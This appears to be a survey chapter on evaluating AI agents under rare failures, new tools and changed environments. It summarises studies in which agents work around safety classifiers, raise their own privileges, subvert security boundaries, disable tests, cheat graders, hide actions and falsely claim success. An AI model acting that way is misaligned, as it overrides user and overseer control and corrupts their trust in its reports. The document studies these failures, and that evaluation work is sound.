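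Detecting very rare failures takes more cases than an audit can provide. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A test with no failures would need 30,000 independent cases to put an upper bound of 0.01 percent on the failure rate. Anthropic regards its inability to characterise very rare behaviours as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation.

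Handwritten scenarios can partly compensate by making a rare situation common in the test. Suppose a model has an opportunity to copy its own weights in one of every 100,000 real sessions. If it declines in 100 independent scenarios with that opportunity, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 3 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall bound of 3 in 10 million sessions. An evaluator who sampled real sessions at random would need 10 million without a failure to reach the same bound.

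This calculation requires a good estimate of how often the situation occurs, and the model must behave the same way in the scenario as in reality. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future deployment simulations: oversample conversations likely to cause failures, then correct for the bias. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at all would be about 10 percent.

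### Failure types that have not appeared yet

An evaluator may also want to know the probability that the next case will show a type of failure not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once in the n cases so far.

A case in the sample would have surprised someone who had seen only the other cases if none of them was of the same type. This happens only when the type appeared once, so the share of surprising cases is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once and n is the number of cases. The probability that the next case will be of a new type should be close to this share, provided that case comes from the same generator.

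Suppose 2,300 independent sessions reveal 12 types of failure, five of which occur only once. The estimated probability that the next session will reveal a new type is 5/2,300, or about 0.22 percent. This is the combined probability of all unseen types, so there could be one type that occurs in 0.22 percent of sessions or a hundred much rarer ones. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful they are.

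The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into types. Suppose three of the five are false reports of completed work (a saved file, a finished test and a sent message) and the other two are unauthorised changes to permissions. If the evaluator uses only these two broader types, one occurs three times and the other twice. No type occurs exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero, although the transcripts are the same.

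Using two sessions per scenario can also make the estimate too low. If both sessions from one scenario show the same unusual failure, it counts as a type that occurred twice. Counting scenarios instead of sessions corrects this. Suppose three of the 12 types occurred twice, each in both sessions from a single scenario. Eight types then come from only one scenario each, and the estimated chance that a new scenario with two sessions will reveal a new type is 8/1,150, or about 0.7 percent.

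If 2,300 independent sessions contain no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but under the 3/n bound the total failure rate could still be as high as 0.13 percent.

Williams and colleagues instead put an upper bound on how common new types of misalignment could be, using about 700,000 sampled items from GPT-5.4's real use. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A type with a rate of 0.00286 percent, or about one in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average. It would have about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the chance of this happening to any of ten such types is at most about 5 percent. The audit found no new type, which supports the conclusion, at 95 percent confidence, that none was more common than about one in 35,000.

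The 3/n formula would give a limit of about one in 233,000 for a single type, assuming that the audit would notice a type that appeared only once. Williams and colleagues' threshold is nearly seven times higher because it allows for several new types and for an audit that needs repeated examples. Their assumption that the audit would find every type with ten examples is still a strong one. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

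All these calculations apply only to the generator that produced the cases. Suppose a fraction u of real cases are outside its support. The failure rate in use is then

(1 − u) × failure rate inside the support + u × failure rate outside it

If u is 2 percent and the upper bound inside the support is 0.13 percent, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1 percent, because the model might fail in every case outside the support. This assumes that cases inside the support occur with the same relative frequencies in testing and in use. Doubling the number of independent test sessions would halve the 0.13 percent bound but leave the other 2 percentage points unchanged. To reduce those, an evaluator would have to add the missing kinds of case to the generator.

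## New kinds of objects, tools and agents

A generator can leave out class novelty, the appearance of a kind of object, tool or agent that was absent before. Researchers have studied it longest in image recognition, where detectors are designed to identify what the OOD literature calls semantic shift. In open-set recognition, a system sorts inputs into known classes and rejects those that belong to none of them.

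### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

A closed classifier assigns every possible input to a class it knows, so it mislabels every input from a new class, as the survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains.

Suppose a classifier identifies two species of moth by wingspan alone. Its training examples of species A measure 30, 31 and 32 mm, and those of species B measure 40, 41 and 42 mm. It picks the species with the closer average, so it calls every moth under 36 mm an A, even one of 15 mm.

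Open-space risk is the share of a class's territory that lies far from any training example. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define it for a class y as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f_y(x) dx / ∫_S f_y(x) dx

Here f_y(x) is the classifier's score for class y at input x, and S is a large ball that contains all the training examples. The open space, O, is what remains of S after removing a small ball of radius r around each example.

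For the moths, let S run from 11 to 51 mm, let r be 1 mm, and let the score be 1 wherever the classifier outputs A and 0 elsewhere. The classifier outputs A across the 25 mm from 11 to 36 mm, but only the 4 mm from 29 to 33 mm are close to a training example, so the open-space risk is 21/25, or 84 percent. If the classifier output A only from 28 to 34 mm, the risk would be 2/6, or 33 percent. Accepting only 29 to 33 mm would reduce the risk to zero, but the classifier would then reject a genuine A of 34 mm. Open-set methods therefore minimise a weighted sum of open-space risk and ordinary classification error.

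Rejecting inputs that the classifier is unsure about does not solve the problem. Suppose it calculates exp(−d/2) for each species, where d is the distance in millimetres from that species' average, and divides by the total to get probabilities. A 36 mm moth is 5 mm from both averages, so each species gets 50 percent, although the moth may just be a large A. A typical A of 31 mm has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3 percent, of being A. The 15 mm moth is 16 mm from A's average and 26 mm from the other, and it also gets 99.3 percent for A because only the difference between the distances matters. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that unknown inputs do not always look uncertain to a learning system.

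Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold can limit open-space risk to any chosen level if the score falls steadily with distance from the training data. A threshold on exp(−d/2) itself, before the division, would reject the 15 mm moth. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) argues that this guarantee means little for modern neural networks. Such networks often scale their internal features to a fixed length, so almost any method can be said to have bounded risk. Known and unknown classes can also have overlapping features, as look-alike species do, which is at least as serious a problem.

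Distance from the training data can still reveal an unfamiliar topic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail, a filter that screens conversations for harm, at the technology company Sangfor. It had let through requests for help with gambling operations, a topic missing from its training data. The requests were plainly worded, so nothing in their form suggested harm. The improved system measures each conversation's average distance from its closest training examples and keeps the conversations whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training data's own distances. Distance alone can't determine whether a cluster of these conversations is a new category of harm, a harmless change of topic or noise, so people decide.

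### New class or new instance

For a language-model agent, the novelty may be a tool, a data format, a category of harm or another AI agent. Each can count as a new class or a new instance, depending on how broadly someone describes it. The placements in this table and of the experiments below are interpretations, not taken from a source.

| What appears | Described narrowly, a new class | Described broadly, a new instance |
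|---|---|---|
| A bank-transfer function | The first tool that moves money | Another function with a name and arguments |
| Raw output from a laboratory instrument | The first file in this format | Another text file |
| A request to help run an illegal casino | The first request about gambling | Another request about crime |
| A partner that never contributes | The first free rider | Another player |

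*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) includes an "out-of-distribution" test of 21 harmful concepts that were absent from training, such as a guillotine execution. All 21 belong to the seven categories used in training, with the guillotine execution falling under violence. They are therefore new classes if each concept counts as a class, but only new instances of known classes if each category does. A good result would support claims about other new concepts within those categories, such as further kinds of violence, but not about an eighth category of harm.

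It is reasonable to define a class at the broadest level at which the correct behaviour stays the same. An agent's first money-transfer tool is then a new class, even if the agent calls it in the same way as a search tool, because a transfer can lose somebody's money and a search can't. A second bank's transfer tool with the same rules is a new instance of that class.

Whether something counts as new also depends on what it is new to. A developer may train a model with thousands of tools but test its refusals only in conversation. Tools are then new relative to the safety test, and the test result may not hold once the model has access to them.

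### From chatbot to agent

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this directly by asking Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older open-weight models, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same prompts and rules in three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations go through, and with one that blocked them.

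The 1,500 runs used five types of prompt, with 50 prompts of each type. One type was a baseline request. The others described the transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic first (complexity), claimed administrative permission (authority) or described an emergency (utility). The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation. In runs without tools, a violation was text that broke the rules, such as advice on how to get around the limit. In runs with tools, it was an attempt to make a prohibited transfer, whether or not the bank blocked it.

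| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Complexity | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Utility | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

In one example, the chatbot refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit. With the permissive tool, the model made two $1,000 transfers, and with the blocking tool it tried to send the full $2,000.

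Because the prompts were identical, the difference is hard to attribute to wording. But the two kinds of violation are not equivalent, since a chatbot that can't move money gives up nothing by declining. The pattern also varies, as Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools in emergencies and never at baseline. The experiment covers one task and two models, so the percentages do not apply to current systems.

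Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82 percent of the complexity runs but completed them in only 41 percent, and conclude that blocking can hide a tendency to break rules. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap may be an artefact, because the sample of 100 appears to combine 50 runs that allowed violations with 50 that blocked them. In that case, 41 percent is the completion rate we would expect if every attempt succeeded in the runs that allowed violations.

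Newer models show a similar gap between words and actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) put six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a law firm, where users tried to get them to retrieve protected data. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in its final message. Instructions to check authorisation beforehand raised the share of its runs without a forbidden call from 31 to 73 percent.

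The scoring is strict. In four of the six workplaces, any call to a tool that reads data counts as forbidden, so a model fails even if it reads a record without sharing it. Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs and the other five models in 21 to 33 percent, but Claude called no tool in 74 percent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent. Safety scores for agents therefore need to be reported with the rate of tool use, because a model that calls no tools avoids every forbidden call.

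*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 384 harmful chat requests with matched versions for agents. Each of five open-weight models made an unsafe tool call for between 10 and 52 percent of the requests it refused in chat. The model with the lowest figure, Command R7B, called a tool on only 11 percent of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Unlike the bank experiment, this one changed the wording as well as the tools, because the agent versions named specific tools to use.

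The researchers also measured an internal signal associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. Restoring the signal to its text-only level prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. At least 80 percent of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

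### Refusals beyond the training format

These comparisons don't show what the models' safety training contained. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled part of that training in *Before Retrieval Begins* by fine-tuning seven small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions, without any tool calls. They then tested whether the models would fetch a web page to help with 296 other harmful requests. The test combined new instances of harmful requests with a format, the tool call, that was absent from the added training.

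In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points. These models still used the tool for at least 94.9 percent of benign requests, but they also still fetched the page for roughly 28 to 51 percent of harmful ones. The other four models gave no clean evidence of transfer, because two stopped calling the tool for benign requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one became noticeably less willing to help with benign requests. Written refusals can therefore carry over to actions, but one training run per model is too few to show how often they will.

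Image models have a similar problem with visual grounding, the task of marking the part of an image that matches a description. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model refused about 10 percent of harmful requests in this format and another refused almost none. Safety fine-tuning raised both models' refusal rates to about 86 percent or more in every category of harm.

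### Held-out categories of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, held out categories of harm instead of a format. They started with a version of Mistral 7B they had trained only to be helpful, whose responses to harmful requests were unsafe more than 90 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary and 500 safety examples. For some copies, the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. They tested the harassment-trained copies with chemical and biological requests, and the copies trained on illegal acts with misinformation requests. Two AI judges had screened the training examples for overlap with the test category.

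Every copy trained on a narrow set of safety examples was much safer than the starting model. The worst of these had a harmful-response rate about 56 percentage points lower, but more than a third of its responses were still harmful. Copies trained on safety examples from many categories did better. Copies whose examples were based on consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based principles handled misinformation about equally well after broad training, but the consequentialist copy did worse than the other two after narrow training.

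The category labels can mislead here too. One item in the chemical and biological test asks where to buy party drugs, and refusing to answer it is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with a weapon.

Categories can cause problems when they are rare in the training data, not only when they are absent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts with more common ones. Models responded harmfully to 29.7 percent of test prompts in the rare categories and 16.5 percent in the common ones. A new training method reduced these rates to 7.5 and 4.4 percent, but the rate for rare categories was still about 1.7 times the rate for common ones.

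When a new category of harm appears, a guardrail model has to recognise that a request is harmful and, separately, that the harm is of a new kind. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested the first ability by removing four risk topics from training. The guardrail did about as well as with full training on three of them, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2 percent. *ProGuard* (2025) tested the second by deleting half the categories from each list of harms. Most guardrail models struggled to tell whether unsafe content fell outside the remaining categories. A filter can therefore block a new kind of harm without alerting anyone that the list needs a new entry.

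### New counterpart agents

An agent can also encounter other agents that behave unlike any it has dealt with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which players pay into a common fund and may lose their remaining money if the group misses a target. The study paired each model with scripted partners who always contributed a fixed amount, and it varied that amount and the risk of loss.

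The type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Risk, alone or in combination with the type of partner, explained at most 5 percent. The models did not always react sensibly to their partners. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners contributed nothing. A test with only one type of partner would have missed most of this variation. The level of description again determines whether a free rider is a new class or an extreme player.

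Some counterparts try to manipulate the agent. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 agents travelling through a simplified New York while 100 others tried to talk them into routes past billboards. The travellers did not know which agents belonged to which group. Over ten rounds of training, the share of travellers that reached their destinations rose from 46.0 percent to a peak of 57.3 percent. Even in the round when they resisted best, 70.7 percent passed a billboard at least once, although travellers immediately rejected more than 90 percent of the misleading suggestions.

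The last two figures are compatible because a traveller has many chances to fail on each journey. If a traveller accepts one suggestion in ten and receives twelve independent ones, the chance of accepting at least one is 72 percent. A test of single replies would make such an agent look much safer than it is over a whole journey. The simulation does not measure how much harm the manipulators' arrival caused, because they were present from the start. Measuring that would require running the same journeys with and without them.

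### Whether broad training makes class novelty unimportant

Large models are trained on text about bank transfers, gambling, weapons and free riders, so arguably hardly any class is new to them. The experiments with held-out harms partly support this objection. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their original training text, and that a few safety examples bring out a generally careful one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the mechanism that produces harmful responses is shared across types of harm. A safeguard that acts on this mechanism might therefore cover categories left out of safety training.

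However, a model can know about a class and still behave unsafely with it. Llama stated the bank's limit correctly as a chatbot but broke it as an agent. Commercial models with broad training are also still safer in some categories of harm than in others. In *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of harm and below 70 in three others, though its successor narrowed the gaps. On the suite's safety-alignment tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 16.8 points. *aiXamine* interprets such gaps as a form of overfitting to the risks covered in training, but they could also arise because some categories have harder questions.

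The objection is therefore stronger for recognising new classes than for acting safely with them. It also doesn't apply to things that did not exist during training, such as a function a company wrote last week to edit its payroll. A model can probably work out what such a function does from its description, but the tool experiments give less reason to expect that the model will refuse to misuse it. Even a familiar tool can start to behave differently, which is a change in dynamics.

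## Changed dynamics in the environment

The dynamics of an environment have changed if the same action in the same state now leads to a different result. Goel and colleagues, who built the grid-world software NovelGym, write this as τ(s, a) ≠ τ′(s, a) for some state s and action a, where the transition function τ gives the next state before the change and τ′ gives it after. In NovelGym, for example, breaking a tree can produce a sapling three time steps later. If breaking the same tree produced nothing, the dynamics would have changed, even if the map, the trees and the possible actions stayed the same.

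NovelGym's transition function also takes other agents' moves as inputs. A rival that starts collecting the diamonds first can therefore ruin the agent's plan without changing the dynamics.

### Observations, permissions and dynamics

As with R-transformations, whether a change counts as a change in dynamics depends on the description of the environment. Making the summarising agent's directory read-only changes the dynamics if the description leaves out write permission, but only the state if the description includes it. The first description is closer to what the agent has been told, because neither the request nor the notes mention the permission.

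A change in dynamics means that the same action has a different result, while a change in observation means that the action has its usual effect but the agent receives different information about it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) illustrates both with map tools. In the observation example, a tool returns the same coordinates but with the word "is" in place of a colon. In the dynamics example, a tool for calculating distances stops accepting "mode 2" and returns an error message specifying "mode 3". One model, trained by reinforcement learning, switched to mode 3. Another, trained on example solutions, ignored the message and continued with its old assumptions.

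A changed permission is harder to separate from changed dynamics, because "permission" has two meanings. If the file system enforces the permission, a forbidden save fails, so the dynamics have changed. But a manager can also announce that nobody may save to the shared directory any more, without changing any settings. The save then works as before, so the dynamics are the same, but the agent should no longer do it.

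When an agent can't save a file, the error message may not show whether the cause is a technical fault or an administrator's decision. Only an administrator's decision is a reason not to look for another way to write to that directory.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

*When Successful Strategies Fail* measures how well agents working on a command line cope with such changes. Its main tool is AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that turns an ordinary task into a pair of tasks that differ only in their environment. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment of files and programs, and a grader script that checks the result.

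The pipeline has five main steps, and GPT-5.5 plays every role in them:

1. A solver attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the pool if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analyser reads these attempts and a reference solution. It lists the assumptions they depend on that the instruction does not guarantee, such as that a certain directory is writable.
3. A generator proposes changes that would each break one assumption but leave the task the same. A filter removes near-duplicates, changes that would be hard to implement and changes that would have little effect.
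4. An implementer makes the change and writes a new reference solution. The pair survives only if the new solution passes, the original one fails, and the solver succeeds at least once in eight attempts at the changed task.
5. A judge reads the solver's attempts at the changed task. It rejects the pair if any successful attempt shows no sign of adaptation, or if any attempt at all includes cheating the grader.

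The changes fall into four dimensions: perception (what the agent expects to find and where), control (the tools and commands it can use), constraints (permissions, resource limits and writable locations) and dynamics (how commands and programs behave). AGNI's "dynamics" is narrower than the definition above, because a read-only directory falls under constraints. The main results combine all four dimensions.

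One task is to create an archive containing two log files. In the changed version, a setting makes the archiving program add a directory name in front of each file name, so the usual command produces the wrong archive. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini identified such a setting as a possible cause, cleared it and rebuilt the archive. In another, it detected the wrong names but repeated the command and stopped without fixing them.

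Some changes produce no error message. In one task, which requires counting warnings in log files, the changed files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the searches and reported that the logs contained none of the words it had searched for.

### The adaptation gap

The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones. The researchers measured it for seven models on 345 pairs from three sets of command-line tasks, with five runs per model on each task. The table gives averages across the models. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gap as a percentage of the original success rate.

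| Task set | Pairs | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of success lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 37 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 16.5 | 29 |

A weak model can have a small gap because its success rate was already low. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral Large 3 fell from 21.1 to 6.9 percent and GPT-5.4 mini from 75.9 to 46.6 percent. Mistral's gap was about half as large, but it lost 67 percent of its successes, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

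Success on the original tasks also did not reliably predict adaptation. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly higher than Kimi 2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 percent against 92.7) but much lower on the changed tasks (61.9 percent against 74.7).

These gaps do not measure how much a typical software update would harm an agent, because AGNI keeps only changes that make the reference solution fail. The comparison between models may also favour GPT-5.5, since every changed task is one that it has solved at least once.

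The change is already in place when a run begins, so the assumption it breaks comes from the model's training, not from earlier experience in that run. In the SAIL-ON trials, by contrast, agents learned from normal cases before the change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) also tests whether agents can revise what they have learned. Its dynamics follow hidden rules that drift, and the agent has to discover the rules and notice when they no longer hold. Current agents have limited success at both.

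### Recognising a change and revising the plan

To measure how much of the gap comes from not knowing about the change, the researchers repeated the Endless Terminals test with instructions that described the exact change but gave no advice on how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7 percent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. For example, a model that had fallen from 90 to 60 percent would rise to about 81.5 percent with average recovery. The rest of the gap reflects the difficulty of completing the changed task with full knowledge of the change.

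The agents' transcripts suggest that they often noticed the change. A judge model marked whether each agent recognised something unexpected, diagnosed the cause and revised its method in a way that got past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6 percent of runs and Grok 4.20 in 80.0 percent. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent of runs and successfully revised its method in 77.5 percent, while Grok managed only 55.3 and 47.1 percent. Grok also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7 percent of runs, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

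Part of this difference may come from the settings, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok ran in its non-reasoning mode. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent. But Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort.

Every model was more likely to complete the task if it diagnosed the cause before revising its method. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96 percent of runs in which it diagnosed the cause first and 68 percent of runs in which it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok, the figures were 64 and 20 percent. Diagnosis may matter more on a command line than in the SAIL-ON trials, because a wrong guess about the cause often leaves the fault in place. But changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix, which would produce the same pattern even if diagnosis did not help.

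### Training for changed environments

Ordinary training on command-line tasks improved success but did not close the gap between original and changed tasks. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 unchanged tasks. On Endless Terminals, its success rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on original tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed ones, so the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

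They then trained another copy on 4,000 of these tasks together with a changed version of each. This copy reached 59.8 percent on original tasks and 29.5 percent on changed ones. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source. Success on its changed tasks was 5.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent after ordinary training.

Having the model label the purpose of each command during training, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, further raised success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks to 37.9 percent. Extra rewards for good habits added little. With one such reward, the share of runs that checked the result after the last change rose from 49.4 to 87.3 percent, but the model almost never declared a task finished.

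In all these experiments, agents were rewarded mainly for passing the grader, which checks the result and not how they achieved it, so such training could also reinforce harmful workarounds. *When Successful Strategies Fail* acknowledges that completing a task may involve harmful actions, but its scores do not measure them.

### Unsafe responses to ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured harmful actions directly. They define an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a benign error, with no attacker involved. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, in seven scenarios that each contained one error. Each scenario also had a matched version without the error.

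The table shows how often agents behaved in ways that the researchers' grading system rated as medium or high severity.

| Error | Runs | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A website limits the number of requests | 180 | 91.7 |
| A protected file requires higher privileges | 180 | 89.4 |
| A local file is missing | 180 | 80.6 |
| The system denies permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0 |
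| A web address returns "not found" | 840 | 69.5 |
| A web page loads without the requested details | 180 | 14.4 |
| A script needs a package that does not exist | 180 | 10.6 |

Software produced the web errors by intercepting the agent's request and returning an error or an incomplete page. These errors fit the definition of changed dynamics well, because the same request now had a different result. A missing file is strictly a change of state, although it also makes an ordinary action fail.

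A smaller study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added 80 runs, for a total of 2,000. Of these, 1,297 (65 percent) contained at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour. The "not found" scenario accounts for a large share of the runs but has little effect on the overall rate, since weighting the seven scenarios in the table equally would give an average of 62 percent.

The researchers list 13 types of unsafe behaviour in five categories: searching beyond the scope of the task, misleading reports, unauthorised contact with outsiders, subverting security boundaries, and unauthorised access to or disclosure of information. Agents did not report about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours to the user. Some of the unreported behaviours were only plans or failed attempts, but agents also did not report 41 percent of those they carried out successfully.

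Under the same grading, the 406 successful runs without errors contained one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones. This is good evidence that the errors triggered the behaviour. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference because it leaves out error-free runs in which the agent failed for another reason.

### How much the meltdown rate depends on the method

GPT-5.4 mini graded the transcripts. On 260 behaviours from GPT-5 runs, its labels matched those of human experts 96.5 percent of the time for type and 89.2 percent for severity. The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 150 transcripts in which GPT-5.4 mini had found a meltdown, and it agreed in 82 percent of them. If the other 18 percent were all false alarms, and the same share held for the rest of the flagged transcripts, the overall meltdown rate would fall from 65 to about 53 percent. Because this second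 check covered only flagged transcripts, it could not detect meltdowns that GPT-5.4 mini had missed.

The rate also depends on how severe a behaviour must be to count. "Low" covers narrow actions with negligible risk, while "medium" can include a plan or a blocked attempt if the risk was greater. Four of the 13 types of behaviour, including attempts to gain higher privileges and the disclosure of private content, can never be rated "low". A single blocked attempt can therefore place a run among the 1,297.

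This is debatable in the protected-file scenario, where the user asks for a value from the file. An agent that raises its own privileges to read the value does what the user asked, but the request doesn't establish that the user is entitled to the contents or that the agent may raise its privileges to get them. An evaluator who treated the request as authorisation would report a lower rate.

The set-ups were permissive as well. Three of the five agent programs had full access to files, tools and the command line. The researchers also provided a simulated email tool, and in the permission-denied scenario agents could obtain administrator rights without a password. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run agents with this much access, but the results provide little evidence about agents that need approval for each risky command. Most of the runs used GPT-5 or related models that are no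 longer current, so the percentages should not be applied to the newest systems.

### Lost competence and unsafe recovery

The adaptation gap measures lost competence, and the meltdown rate measures unsafe behaviour after an error. A run can be complete or incomplete, and safe or unsafe, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe behaviour | Safe recovery | Safe stop |
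| Unsafe behaviour | Unsafe recovery | Unsafe failure |

The success rate on AGNI's changed tasks combines the two outcomes in the "completed" column. The meltdown rate combines the two in the "unsafe behaviour" row. Neither study shows how often completion and unsafe behaviour occur in the same run. If an agent completes 60 percent of tasks and behaves unsafely in 65 percent of runs, the share of runs with unsafe recovery could be anywhere from 25 to 60 percent.

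The results can't be combined directly because the tasks differ. Every AGNI task has a solution, while some of the meltdown scenarios involve a file that does not exist, so the right response is to tell the user. AGNI also discards any change that led the solver to try to cheat the grader. This makes the adaptation scores more trustworthy, but it removes some of the changes most likely to provoke unsafe behaviour.

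The two studies could even classify the same action differently. *When Successful Strategies Fail* gives restoring write access to a read-only directory as an example of adaptation. Jha and colleagues list changing access controls as an unsafe behaviour. The right classification depends on who made the directory read-only and why, which a grader cannot determine from the finished files.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *The Detour Is the Danger* that an agent can recover unsafely from a fault and still complete its task. They studied what agents did when a step in a task failed, including protective steps such as backing up a file before editing it. In 50 runs, the agent continued without a required protection after a fault. It completed the task in 39 of them, so a test that measured only completion would have counted those 39 as successful adaptation.

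Faults can also make agents' reports less accurate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on matched tasks with and without various hazards. Adding faults raised the share of runs with an unjustified claim of success from 27.4 to 39.8 percent. Collateral harm rose only from 1.5 to 3.5 percent. The contrast with the 65 percent rate in *Agent Meltdowns* suggests that such figures depend heavily on the tasks, the agent's access and the definition of harm.

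### Whether better adaptation is safer

Agents that adapt better are plausibly also safer. According to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), coding agents that fail at complex tasks mainly resort to unauthorised changes and deception. An agent that could find a legitimate solution would have less need for either. In the AGNI tests, the models that adapted well also tended to find the cause of a problem instead of repeating what had already failed.

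The argument is weaker if agents adapt by refusing to give up. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested this with three tasks in which a documented rule made the user's instruction impossible to carry out. The study varied whether the agent's set-up encouraged it to keep working until the task was complete. With this encouragement, the rate of rule violations rose from 38.9 to 68.8 percent across three open-weight models. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), persistence also led to more violations across 12 open models. When the rule was part of the working environment, most violations came after the agent had read the rule and written it down, so ignorance of the rule was not the main cause. Both studies added persistence from outside the model, and the effect may differ in models that have learned it through training.

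Jha and colleagues' small study of Claude Code suggests the same. They counted 52 medium- and high-severity behaviours in a mode that keeps the agent working towards a goal, compared with 39 in normal mode. Runs with meltdowns were also longer than other runs with errors, but this is weaker evidence about persistence because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something unsafe.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured persistence, unsafe requests and repair success in the same runs. They asked eight models to fix software bugs but added obstacles, such as source code that only an administrator could change. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to know that it needed outside help. Agents reached this point after 7.5 steps on average, but then made another 38.9 tool calls. About a third continued to the 80-step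 limit.

Unsafe requests, such as trying to read protected credentials or disabling tests, occurred in 3.89 percent of these runs, always after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Most tool calls came after that point, but some unsafe requests would have come earlier if they were spread evenly over each run.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The average number of calls after the evidence was sufficient fell to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request fell to 0.68 percent. Success on tasks without obstacles hardly changed, so the agents became safer without becoming noticeably better at repairing software. An earlier study, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), likewise found that explicitly allowing agents to quit made them safer with little loss of helpfulness.

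Stopping too readily is also a problem. GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes handed over a task because of a fault that would have cleared after another try. Its success rate on tasks with recoverable faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent.

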